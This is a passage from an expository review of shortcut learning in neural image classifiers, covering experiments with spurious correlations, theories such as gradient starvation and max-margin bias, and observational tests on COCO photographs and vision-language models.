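This factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. For the triangles, with λ = 0.98, it is 0.08, so the signal for learning shape would be about one-thirteenth as strong as without the correlation. Half of that signal would come from the 20 counterexamples. The calculation assumes that the network already relies on the correlated feature and has barely begun to learn the target, which is only roughly true of real training.

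When Qiu and colleagues gave the network 20,000 fixed examples instead of an endless supply, many runs ended with the target poorly learned rather than just learned late. The relative difficulty of the concepts also mattered for images. They stacked photographs of cars and trucks with simpler pictures that matched the label 95% of the time. Pictures that were harder to tell apart, such as dresses and coats, did less damage than the digits 0 and 1. Pretrained networks were much less affected by both simple shortcuts and strong correlations than networks trained from random weights.

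### A shortcut from a handful of images

A correlated concept can affect a classifier even when it is rare. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to only a few training images of one class. The patterns included small squares and faint noise across the whole image. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000.

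They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. On all three datasets, one to three marked training images were enough to raise this count significantly for the strongest noise pattern. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had more effect than small ones.

Three marked images in a class of 6,000 give a correlation coefficient of only about 0.02 between the pattern and the label, compared with 0.96 for the triangles. The coefficient is low because the pattern is rare. Every training image with the pattern belongs to the same class, so no training image contradicts the shortcut. Yang and colleagues analyzed a linear regression version of the experiment mathematically and found that the effect jumps as soon as the share of marked examples rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong relative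 to the surrounding noise.

A rise of 0.1 in a probability does not always change the network's answer, and errors appeared only with more marked training images. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks on CIFAR-10, so testing on ordinary images would have missed the shortcut.

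The effect was less consistent in natural images. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled by object and context, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training set, then put back a few images of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, ten such images, less than 0.02% of the training set, made a pretrained network significantly more likely to assign other objects in that context to the same class.

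A cue's frequency (how often it appears) must be distinguished from its purity (how often it indicates the same class when it appears). *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) varied both in text, using actors' names in reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data and always with the same sentiment, the model misclassified every review in which a name appeared with the opposite sentiment. With rarer names that matched the sentiment only 80% of the time, accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4%. Frequency also matters for images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to a growing share of one class's training images, and accuracy on that class fell as the share rose because the test images had no patch.

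### A patch, a background and a tint

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares different kinds of cue at the same match probabilities. Each training set had 20,000 images of Fashion-MNIST clothing pasted onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds, with the clothing as the target. The correlated concept was a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched one of the ten clothing classes with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

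A ResNet-18 trained from random weights was tested on images that showed only the clothing or only the cue. When the cue was the square, the network did better on the cue alone than on the clothing alone at all three values of p. When the cue was the background or the tint, it mostly did better on the clothing at p = 0.5, about equally well on both at 0.8, and better on the cue at 0.95.

Images that show a cue in isolation are unusual, so this test shows how well the network can use each piece of evidence alone, but not how it weighs them together. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested complete images in which the cue appeared at random. Accuracy on these images fell as p rose, most strongly for the square and the tint. A pretrained Vision Transformer started with higher accuracy, but its results led to the same general conclusions.

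The network relied more on the coloured square than on the background, even though the square covers far fewer pixels. In the experiment with circles and squares, the larger object had more influence, so size is probably only one of several things that make a cue available. The coloured square is always in the same place and looks the same for a given class, while backgrounds of one type vary from photograph to photograph.

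### A threshold or a gradual rise

Some results do look like a threshold. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, gave each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour and tested a small convolutional network on images without borders:

| p | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.2% |
| 0.80 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.00 | 10.2% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 lowered accuracy by 48.3 points and left the network at chance. On the same photographs, the conflict accuracy of Park and colleagues' fully trained networks fell earlier, halving between p = 0.10 and p = 0.50. The two experiments used different cues, a border and a texture, and also different tests, since a missing border is less misleading than a texture from the wrong class.

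Together, the experiments suggest that reliance on the shortcut rises gradually with p, usually more steeply towards p = 1. There is no general value of p at which networks switch from one concept to the other. An easy cue, such as the coloured square, can dominate at 0.5, while a less available one may not dominate until 0.95.

The length of training can make a gradual rise look like a threshold. If the slowdown factor of Qiu and colleagues applied throughout training, the time needed to learn the target would be proportional to 1/(4λ(1 − λ)). A network trained for twice as long as it would need without the correlation could then learn the target up to about λ = 0.85. Training for ten times as long would raise the limit to 0.97, and a hundred times to 0.997. This rough estimate suggests that two researchers could find different thresholds in the same data if one stopped training earlier.

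When the correlation is exactly 1, the factor is zero, and extra training does not help. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the simpler feature inevitably dominates in a small network when the correlation is as strong as possible.

Truong and Truong propose that weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks a network's weights, governs how quickly the network abandons a shortcut. Their own image experiments give this little support. At p = 0.95, accuracy without borders was 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay, and the delay before networks abandoned the shortcut did not vary with decay as predicted.

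The number of counterexamples matters separately from their share. At p = 0.98, a set of 1,000 images has 20 counterexamples and a set of a million has 20,000. A large network can memorise 20 images, after which they no longer push it towards the target. Memorising 20,000 is harder, which fits Marty and colleagues' finding that more data favours the reliable rule.

A few well-chosen counterexamples can still have a large effect. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) started with CIFAR-10 classifiers that had learned to rely on a small marker. Adding the marker changed the answer for 33.5% of test images that did not show cars. Five more epochs of training that included 50 counterexamples reduced this to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. A matched set of 50 images without the marker helped much less.

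The strength of the correlation also affects how much a remedy can improve on standard training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several remedies on altered handwritten digits, using test images with the correlation reversed. No remedy substantially outperformed standard training when the correlated concept matched the label in up to 85% of training images. At 95%, most remedies raised the AUROC by about 5–10%, and at 98% the differences between them were larger. On chest X-rays, the gains followed the strength of the correlation less closely.

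## Theory of why training favours the correlated concept

Sometimes a classifier that relies on colour is making the best possible use of its training data. Suppose that colour and shape are conditionally independent, meaning that within each class the colour of an image gives no hint of how clearly its shape appears. If the classes are equally common, the evidence from the two concepts simply adds up:

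ln(P(triangle) / P(not a triangle)) = evidence from shape + evidence from colour

The left side is called the log-odds. In the running example, 98% of triangles are red, compared with 2% of other shapes, so red adds ln(0.98/0.02) = ln(49) ≈ 3.9 to the log-odds. Any other colour subtracts the same amount. The best classifier for the training distribution therefore predicts the class that colour indicates whenever the shape evidence is weaker than 3.9.

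If the images are so blurred that the visible outline indicates the right class only 90% of the time, the outline shifts the log-odds by ln(9), about 2.2, in one direction or the other. Colour always outweighs this, so the best classifier is the red detector. If the outline were 99% reliable, it would shift the log-odds by 4.6 and always outweigh colour.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) discusses a continuous version in which each concept is a number scattered around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best rule divides each number by its variance and adds the results. As the variance of the target concept shrinks to zero, its term dominates the sum, and the correlated concept no longer affects the prediction.

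This explanation applies to any learning method that comes close to the best classifier. It does not explain the results with clean shapes, where shape alone determines every training label and colour adds no information. It also does not explain all of the reliance that Hermann and colleagues measured, because they had already subtracted the reliance that the best classifier would show. It is harder to explain why networks use colour when they could do without it.

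### Many images cost more to fit than a few

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Let s be a number for shape, positive for triangles and negative for other figures, and let colour be +1 for red and −1 for anything else. The classifier computes

score = a × s + c × colour

and answers "triangle" if the score is positive. The margin of an image is its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so a positive margin means a correct answer. The size, or norm, of the weights is √(a² + c²).

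Many sets of weights may classify all the training images correctly. A theorem shows that, given unlimited time, gradient descent on the usual classification losses moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest norm among all sets of weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

Real classifiers learn shortcuts, although that theorem at first seems to rule them out. If s is exactly +1 or −1 in every image, majority images need a + c ≥ 1 and counterexamples need a − c ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1 and c = 0, so colour gets no weight, however rare the counterexamples are. Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain why real classifiers differ from this result.

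They call their first explanation geometric skew. Real shapes vary in how easy they are to recognise, and a large group will contain harder cases than a small one. Suppose the least clear of the 980 majority images has a shape value of 0.2, while the least clear of the 20 counterexamples has a value of 1. The requirements become 0.2a + c ≥ 1 and a − c ≥ 1.

| Solution | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Norm |
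|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Max-margin | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.80 |

Both solutions classify all 1,000 training images correctly, but the second has much smaller weights. It uses colour to classify the unclear majority images and needs only enough shape weight to outweigh colour in the 20 exceptions. However, it gives a negative score to new non-red triangles with shape values below 0.4, because the training set contained no such images to prevent this.

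With many inputs the same economy applies: the classifier handles the majority with colour and adds a small set of weights that fits the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues express the skew as a ratio r. Its numerator is the norm needed to classify the counterexamples by the target concept alone, and its denominator is the norm needed to classify all the images that way. Apart from small correction terms, they prove that the max-margin weight on colour lies between

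1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.2, which gives loose bounds of 0.1 and 4 around the actual value of 0.67. As the counterexamples disappear, r falls to 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. If the weight is above 0.5, changing the colour turns a margin of 1 negative.

The theorem assumes a linear model with fixed features and infinite training time. It also assumes an easy task, in which the target concept determines the label and looks the same in training and testing, while the correlated concept takes two values, is conditionally independent of the target, and is a separate input. Nagarajan and colleagues did not prove that larger datasets need larger weights, but observed it when they passed handwritten digits through 50,000 fixed random features. They suspect it holds because larger samples contain more hard cases. When they attached a two-valued "colour" to the digits and reversed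 it in the test, accuracy fell gradually as the training correlation rose. Experiments on synthetic images also show reliance on the correlated concept rising gradually with the correlation, which supports the theorem on this point.

The argument also explains a failure in which colour and label were unrelated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, with only about 20 green images among 18,000. On a test set of green images, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. They explain that subtracting the green channel from the blue gives a copy of the picture for blue images and a negative of it for green ones. This difference therefore indicates the animal in nearly all the training images but is misleading in the green ones. Checking only for nameable concepts correlated with the label would not have revealed this shortcut.

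### Gradient descent sheds colour slowly

The second answer, statistical skew, applies even where the max-margin solution ignores colour, because real training stops long before infinity. Take the simple case again, with s equal to +1 or −1, and let p be the share of images in which colour matches the label. If the loss is e^(−margin) and the weights start at zero, Nagarajan and colleagues can solve the course of training exactly:

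a + c = ln(1 + 2pt)

a − c = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Here t is training time, in units of steps multiplied by their size. The first line is also the margin of the majority images and the second that of the counterexamples. For p = 0.98 the formulas give:

| t | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Colour ÷ shape | Majority margin | Counterexample margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.04 |
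| 10 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.65 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 7.58 | 3.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.54 | 1.95 | 0.16 | 14.49 | 10.60 |

At the start, all images have the same loss, so the gradient for the colour weight is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 times the gradient for the shape weight, and the two weights grow almost together. The colour weight never falls, but levels off at ½ ln(49), or 1.95. This is the value it would reach if colour were the only cue, since this loss is smallest when the score equals half the log-odds. Colour matters less over time only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic. Halving the ratio of colour weight to shape weight from its value at t = 1,000 requires training about 300 times as long.

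The counterexample margin is positive throughout, so in this example the classifier never misclassifies an image of the original kind. The harm is that the margin is small. At t = 100, the classifier would misclassify a non-red triangle with a shape value below 0.53.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic rate for any easy task without geometric skew. To look for the effect in neural networks, they needed data with statistical skew but no geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a matching cue and one with a conflicting cue, then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stays the same. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set.

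The two skews may explain the parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues, though parity functions are far from linear. When fresh examples never ran out, a strong correlation only delayed learning, which slow training alone would explain. With a fixed set of examples, many runs never learned the target well. This may be because the network could also fit the few exceptions to the correlation separately, which is the geometric skew.

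### Gradient starvation

Both skews concern the weights on shape and colour as parts of one solution. In another line of theory, learning one concept removes the training signal for learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis of features that occur at different frequencies within a class.

The cause is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. An image's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong label, which for two classes is 1/(1 + e^margin). This is 0.5 at the start of training. Once colour alone has given an image a margin of 5, it is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its initial value, and at a margin of 10 it is about one eleven-thousandth. The image still contains as much information about shape, but it barely affects the weights any more.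 If colour matches the label in every image, this happens across the whole training set. Qiu and colleagues' slowdown factor of 4λ(1 − λ) describes the same effect when some counterexamples remain.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a theorem. It considers a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its parameters, and breaks the network's behaviour into features, each with a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when the two features overlap slightly and feature 1 is stronger. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and features that stay fixed during training. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a network that responds less to feature 2 may still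 classify an image correctly.

Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane that only a curved boundary can separate. Moving the two classes slightly apart opens a narrow gap, so a straight boundary also works. A network with 500 hidden units then learned the straight boundary and ignored the points' vertical position entirely, even though the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

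The same paper's better-known test, on coloured digits, is less relevant to the harder question because colour was the more reliable cue in training. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that read every digit correctly could score only 75%. A classifier trained in the standard way scored 23.7% when the colours were reversed. The log-odds argument would predict much the same failure.

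The experiments with synthetic images fit gradient starvation well. Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the photographs stacked under digits, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training could make the unused concept harder to decode. The max-margin solution does not explain why a concept would go completely unused. In a linear model where two concepts both predict every label and one signal is twice as strong, that solution still gets a fifth of its margin from the weaker signal. However, digits and photographs also differ in complexity, which neither theory describes directly.

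### Memorising the exceptions with noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that a preference for simple or quickly learned features describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a more reliable feature fails to take over later, or why a classifier prefers one linear feature to another. They instead attribute shortcut learning to training's bias towards the max-margin solution.

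They use artificial data in which each example has three parts:

x = (B × colour, label, noise)

The first entry is the correlated concept, multiplied by a factor B. The second is the target concept, which always equals the label. The rest are random noise, which stands in for the irrelevant detail in an image. In the main experiment, B was 10, and a linear classifier learned from 1,000 examples with 300 entries each. The correlated concept matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples.

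A classifier that used only the second entry would have classified every example correctly. The trained classifier fitted all the training examples, with a final loss of around one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where colour matched the label and about 30% accurate on the others.

The explanation is that noise offers a cheap way to handle exceptions. In many dimensions, two random noise patterns are almost at right angles, so a classifier can add weights that respond strongly to the noise in particular training examples and hardly at all to anything else. Suppose there are k exceptions and d noise dimensions, and ignore the small amount of interference between patterns. The cost is then easy to work out:

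1. Colour needs a weight of 1/B to give the matching examples a margin of 1. This gives the exceptions a margin of −1.
2. Noise weights must raise each exception by 2 to bring it to a margin of 1. Each noise pattern has a squared length of about d, so the patterns of the exceptions each need a weight of 2/d.
3. The norm of the whole solution is √(1/B² + 4k/d).

With 20 exceptions, 300 noise dimensions and B = 10, a classifier that uses colour and memorises the exceptions by their noise has norm 0.53, while one that uses only the target concept has norm 1. The lower-norm classifier labels every training example correctly. But a new exception has different noise, so the memorised correction does not apply and the classifier labels it by colour.

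The full proof must control the interference and compare this solution with all those that rely more on the target. Puli and colleagues show that, with high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on colour than on the target if exceptions make up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large dataset, there are enough noise dimensions for the number of exceptions, and colour is amplified enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. Multiplying the loss on the exceptions does not change the max-margin solution, but discarding majority examples can.

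The result holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, whereas most earlier work requires an overparameterised model. It also goes further than the bounds of Nagarajan and colleagues, which show that colour gets some weight but not whether that weight causes errors. Puli and colleagues give an example in which colour has a positive weight and test accuracy is still 100%.

Limiting the margins should help if the pursuit of large margins is the problem. Puli and colleagues prove that in their setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier that gives every training example exactly the same margin must rely on the target alone. They then tested losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One is a penalty on the square of the score, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for a different reason, to counter gradient starvation. This penalty raised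 test accuracy to 100% on the artificial data, while an ordinary penalty on large weights reached only about 50%. The contrast was the same with a small neural network. On Waterbirds, the margin-limiting losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, with group labels used to choose the settings.

The argument depends on noise in the inputs, and the synthetic experiments indirectly support this. Hermann and colleagues' artificial inputs contained only two features, so there was no noise with which to memorise exceptions. This may be why their linear networks showed little bias. A theory of linear classifiers cannot explain why a single ReLU layer was enough to produce a bias. Memorisation also plays no part when every triangle is red, because there are then no exceptions to memorise.

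### Shortcuts under squared loss

Researchers can test the max-margin account by training classifiers with squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the score and the label and so does not reward ever larger margins. If margin maximisation were the only major cause of shortcuts, these classifiers should largely avoid them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that they still learn shortcuts.

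The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one image would change the network's score for another. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two scores with respect to the network's parameters. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed during training, and for a linear network it is proportional to the inner product of the images.

An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of scores across images that training learns independently of the other patterns. Under squared loss, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. If colour has ten times the eigenvalue of shape, 63% of the initial error for shape remains when the error for colour has fallen to 1% of its initial value.

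The kernel analysis assumes that images form clusters, each with a certain share π of the data, a mean of length m and some random scatter. In a linear network, the directions of large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Speed alone would not matter if the rest caught up, but the analysis also gives the final weights. When the cluster means are at right angles, the weight for each cluster has the size

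πm / (σ² + πm²),

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. Without scatter, the share π cancels and every cluster has equal influence. With scatter, large clusters have more.

For the four groups of the triangle example, with m = 1 and σ² = 0.05, the formula gives weights of 0.91 for the majority groups and 0.17 for the minority groups. The classifier then labels 99.9% of new majority-group images correctly, but only 72% of new minority-group images. Equal weights would give 98.7% accuracy in all four groups. Minimising squared loss does not produce equal weights because each weight also adds random variation to the scores of all the other images, 98% of which belong to the majority groups. Placing the four means at right angles is a simplification, since red and blue triangles share a shape.

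This result describes the best linear solution with unlimited data, so it does not depend on memorisation or the max-margin limit. The analysis also shows that as the margin-limiting penalty grows, the relative weights under cross-entropy approach those under squared loss, which still favour the large clusters.

The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the target concept. Puli and colleagues assume it has no noise, and squared loss would recover it exactly on their data because the second entry of each example equals the label. The kernel analysis allows scatter in every direction, which is closer to photographs. The theorem of Puli and colleagues therefore still holds, and margin maximisation is enough to produce a shortcut under its conditions. But margin maximisation cannot be the only main cause, because shortcuts also arise without it.

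The kernel paper's experiments support the same conclusion as its mathematics, but less strongly. The test closest to the shape experiments used handwritten digits whose colour matched the class 95% of the time. On a test set with balanced colours, a small network scored about 92% under cross-entropy, squared loss and the margin penalty, compared with more than 98% for the same task on ordinary digits. The shortcut persisted when the loss changed, but its effect was mild. Even if all the errors were on images whose colour conflicted with their class, the network classified at least 84% of those images correctly. On Waterbirds, accuracy was also about 82% under all three losses. Puli and colleagues did find an improvement on that dataset, but they tuned the penalty for each dataset, while the kernel experiments kept it at one value.

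Another gap in the theory is that a feature the network learns quickly does not always dominate in the end, because a longer cluster mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. The theory also cannot describe a network that develops new features during training, because the infinite-width kernel never changes.

### Batch size and input noise

Unlike the accounts above, Li and colleagues take into account the number of images in each training step. They model training as a game in which each image pushes the network towards either the target concept or the shortcut, and pushes that reduce the image's loss more become more common. The game has two stable outcomes, one for each concept. They predict that computing every step from the full training set leads to the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches leads to the target.

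In their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce shortcut bias. The network also learned colour first and later relied mainly on the digit. But the theory assumes squared loss and, less plausibly, that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two concepts. Researchers usually train image networks in small batches, and those networks still learn shortcuts, so batch size is probably only one influence on whether a network relies on a shortcut.

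Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut. In their theory, a concept contributes a signal of strength β to the similarities between images, and the noise has strength σ. If β is larger than σ, the leading patterns in the data retain a share 1 − σ²/β² of the concept. Otherwise, they retain essentially none of it. For example, if colour has strength 3 and shape has strength 1.5, the patterns retain 89% of colour and 56% of shape at a noise level of 1. At a noise level of 2, they retain 56% of colour and essentially none of shape. The experiment also fits another explanation, in which noise makes the shape of each digit less certain, so a classifier gains more from following colour.

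## Observational evidence from photographs and medical images

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the correlation themselves. Ordinary photographs contain correlations that no one designed, such as skis usually appearing with a skier, or a microwave with an oven. The Waterbirds images fall in between, because the birds are real but researchers chose the backgrounds. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a classifier predicts one object from another. They can compare its results on photographs with and without the other object, or edit that object out of a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

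### Skis with and without a skier

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, made the first kind of comparison on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 171 kinds of object and material. Of the 82,783 training photographs, 2,209 show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one. The team trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to identify which of the 171 kinds appear in a photograph.

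To find the objects most affected, they held back a fifth of the training photographs and calculated, for each object b and possible companion z,

bias(b, z) = (mean predicted probability of b in photographs of b with z) / (mean predicted probability of b in photographs of b without z).

Every photograph in this formula contains b, so the ratio would be close to 1 if the network ignored z and the two sets of photographs were otherwise alike. For each object, Singh and colleagues kept the companion with the highest ratio, provided it appeared in at least 20% of the object's photographs. They then took the 20 objects with the highest ratios and measured average precision on separate test photographs. To calculate average precision for an object, they ranked the photographs by the network's score for it. For each photograph containing the object, they found the share of photographs ranked at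 or above it that also contained the object, and they averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Object | Companion | Bias ratio | Average precision without companion | Average precision with companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 2.8 | 91.5 |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 14.8 | 91.3 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 53.5 | 97.6 |
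| Microwave | Oven | 2.08 | 35.3 | 60.9 |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 3.70 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Mean of all 20 pairs | | | 24.5 | 66.2 |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got almost the same means, 23.9 and 65.0. Of the 20 objects they identified with their own network, 18 were also on the original list.

The gap is real, but it overstates how much the network depends on the companion. Kim, Zhang and colleagues report the make-up of the test set for skis: 984 photographs with skis and a person, 9 with skis alone, and 39,511 without skis. The photographs without skis are included in both rankings, the one for skis with a person and the one for skis alone. Suppose a network recognised skis equally well in both groups, ranking two-thirds of the ski photographs in each above all but 50 of those without skis. Skis would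 then appear in 656 of the top 706 photographs (93%) in the first ranking, but in only 6 of the top 56 (11%) in the second. A large gap in average precision can therefore arise simply because skis without a person are rare.

The rare photographs may also be harder to classify. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards with riders are mostly photographed from similar angles, while skateboards alone appear from more varied ones. Many of the photographs that their classifiers still got wrong were badly lit or showed the object very small. The bias ratio depends on how hard the photographs in each group are, though not on how many there are.

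Singh and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the training. Whenever a training photograph showed one of the 20 objects without its companion, they held half of the network's final features constant, so that the other half had to learn to recognise the object alone. They also gave these photographs more weight. Average precision for skis without a person rose from 2.8 to 27.0, and with a person it hardly changed (91.2). The test photographs were the same as before, so their rarity and difficulty cannot explain the improvement. At least part of the original failure must have come from what the network had learned.

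Simpler remedies reduced performance more on photographs that included the companion. Multiplying the loss by ten for objects without their companions raised the mean from 24.5 to 30.4 on photographs without the companion, but lowered it from 66.2 to 60.8 on those with it. Discarding every training photograph in which a pair appeared together raised the first mean to 28.4 but lowered the second to 28.7. This removed 29,332 photographs, including most of the examples from which the network could learn what skis look like.

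### Editing the person out

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used both kinds of evidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO, the collection on which COCO-Stuff is based. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in photographs without them. They then covered the person with a grey box in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, leaving the racket visible. The network's prediction about the racket changed in 63% of cases.

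Editing the player out of a photograph gives stronger evidence than comparing separate photographs with and without players. In a separate photograph, a racket without a player may be lying in a bag or hanging in a shop, and any of these differences could make it harder to recognise. After an edit, the racket still has the same size, angle and lighting. A heat map of the pixels that influence the answer cannot replace this test. In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples, the map suggested that the network was not using the person, but the network missed the racket once they removed the person. It also reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the person.

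An edit can still change more than intended. The grey box covers the player's clothes and everything else in its rectangle, so the test does not show whether the network relies on a person or specifically on a person in tennis clothes. The box is also unlike anything in the training photographs, which may itself affect the network's output. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would show how much of the 63% comes from the box itself.

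Artefacts cause a different problem when researchers train on edited images. If the only edited photographs are those of rackets with the person covered, every grey box accompanies a racket, and the network can learn to detect boxes. Plumb and colleagues therefore removed rackets from some photographs and people from others, so that half of the edited images contained a racket. They also measured accuracy only on unedited photographs. On a balanced test, retraining the last layer on these images raised average precision across the affected pairs only from 46.2 to 47.3. It helped much more in distinguishing runways from streets, where the network had relied on aeroplanes and the figure rose from 48.9 to 83.2.

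The correlation is weaker for the tennis racket than for the red triangle. People appear in 99% of the racket photographs but also in about 54% of all COCO photographs, so the correlation coefficient is only about 0.15. A network that answered "racket" whenever it detected a person would nearly always be wrong. The network must instead combine the presence of a person with other evidence, which is consistent with all of its false alarms being on photographs with people.

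Those false alarms were rare. The network was right on 99.5% of photographs with a person and no racket, but there were so many of these photographs that they accounted for about 40% of all its errors.

Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object from a photograph changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs were almost uncorrelated. One was toothbrush and person, although people appear in 54% of photographs with a toothbrush, the same share as in the whole collection. Another pair, tie and cat, was negatively correlated.

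A strong correlation also did not always produce a shortcut. For 13 pairs of objects, Plumb and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 photographs with increasingly strong correlations. For 5 of the pairs, accuracy on a balanced test fell little or not at all, even when the correlation was nearly perfect. Counting how often objects appear together is therefore a poor way to predict which shortcuts a network will learn. This fits the synthetic experiments, in which the ease of detecting a cue mattered as well as its reliability.

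### Captions that mention a missing object

Some systems match pictures with sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) tested whether these systems make the same mistake. They removed an object from a photograph, filled the gap by inpainting (using a model that generates a plausible background), and had the system find the best-matching sentence in a large collection of captions. After they removed the frisbee from a photograph of dogs, CLIP, a widely used system, returned a sentence about two dogs sharing a frisbee.

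A caption counted as correct if it left out the removed object and mentioned what remained. CLIP's first choice was correct for 58.6% of the edited COCO photographs. Its score rose to 59.8% after further training on ordinary COCO captions, and to 70.1% when that training also included 45,467 edited photographs with matching captions. Its performance on ordinary retrieval stayed almost the same. On Flickr30k, a smaller collection, adding edited photographs to the training raised the score only from 60.2% to 61.4%.

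The remaining 41.4% of CLIP's original answers failed either because the caption named a missing object or because it omitted something still in the picture. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with inpainted images, since the training and test photographs went through the same process.

Inpainting avoids leaving an obvious grey box, but it works only when enough of the picture remains to fill the gap convincingly. Kim, Koepke and colleagues excluded edits that would cover 70% or more of the picture. They also required the removed area to cover less than 40% of any object they meant to keep. Other fillings for the training images gave similar results, with 67.9% for a blur, 68.9% for black and 69.1% for the average colour. The choice of filling thus mattered much less than whether the training included edited photographs.

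### Vision-language models and absent objects

Large vision-language models answer questions about images in free text. When such a model reports an object that is not in the image, researchers call the error object hallucination. *SpurLens* (2025) compared photographs that all lacked a given object and found that models reported the object significantly more often when a cue that usually accompanies it was present. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for birds was a bird feeder. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) validated 124 misleading patterns in realistic questions about images, and even the strongest of 15 models often relied on them.

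Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, again by editing photographs. In *MissingBench-Verified*, they removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and checked the results by eye. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The table shows five of the models, and its last column gives the scores that Guo and colleagues measured on RH-Bench, an earlier test in which the missing object is only loosely related to the scene.

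| Model | Correct on original photographs | Correct after removal | RH-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | not tested |

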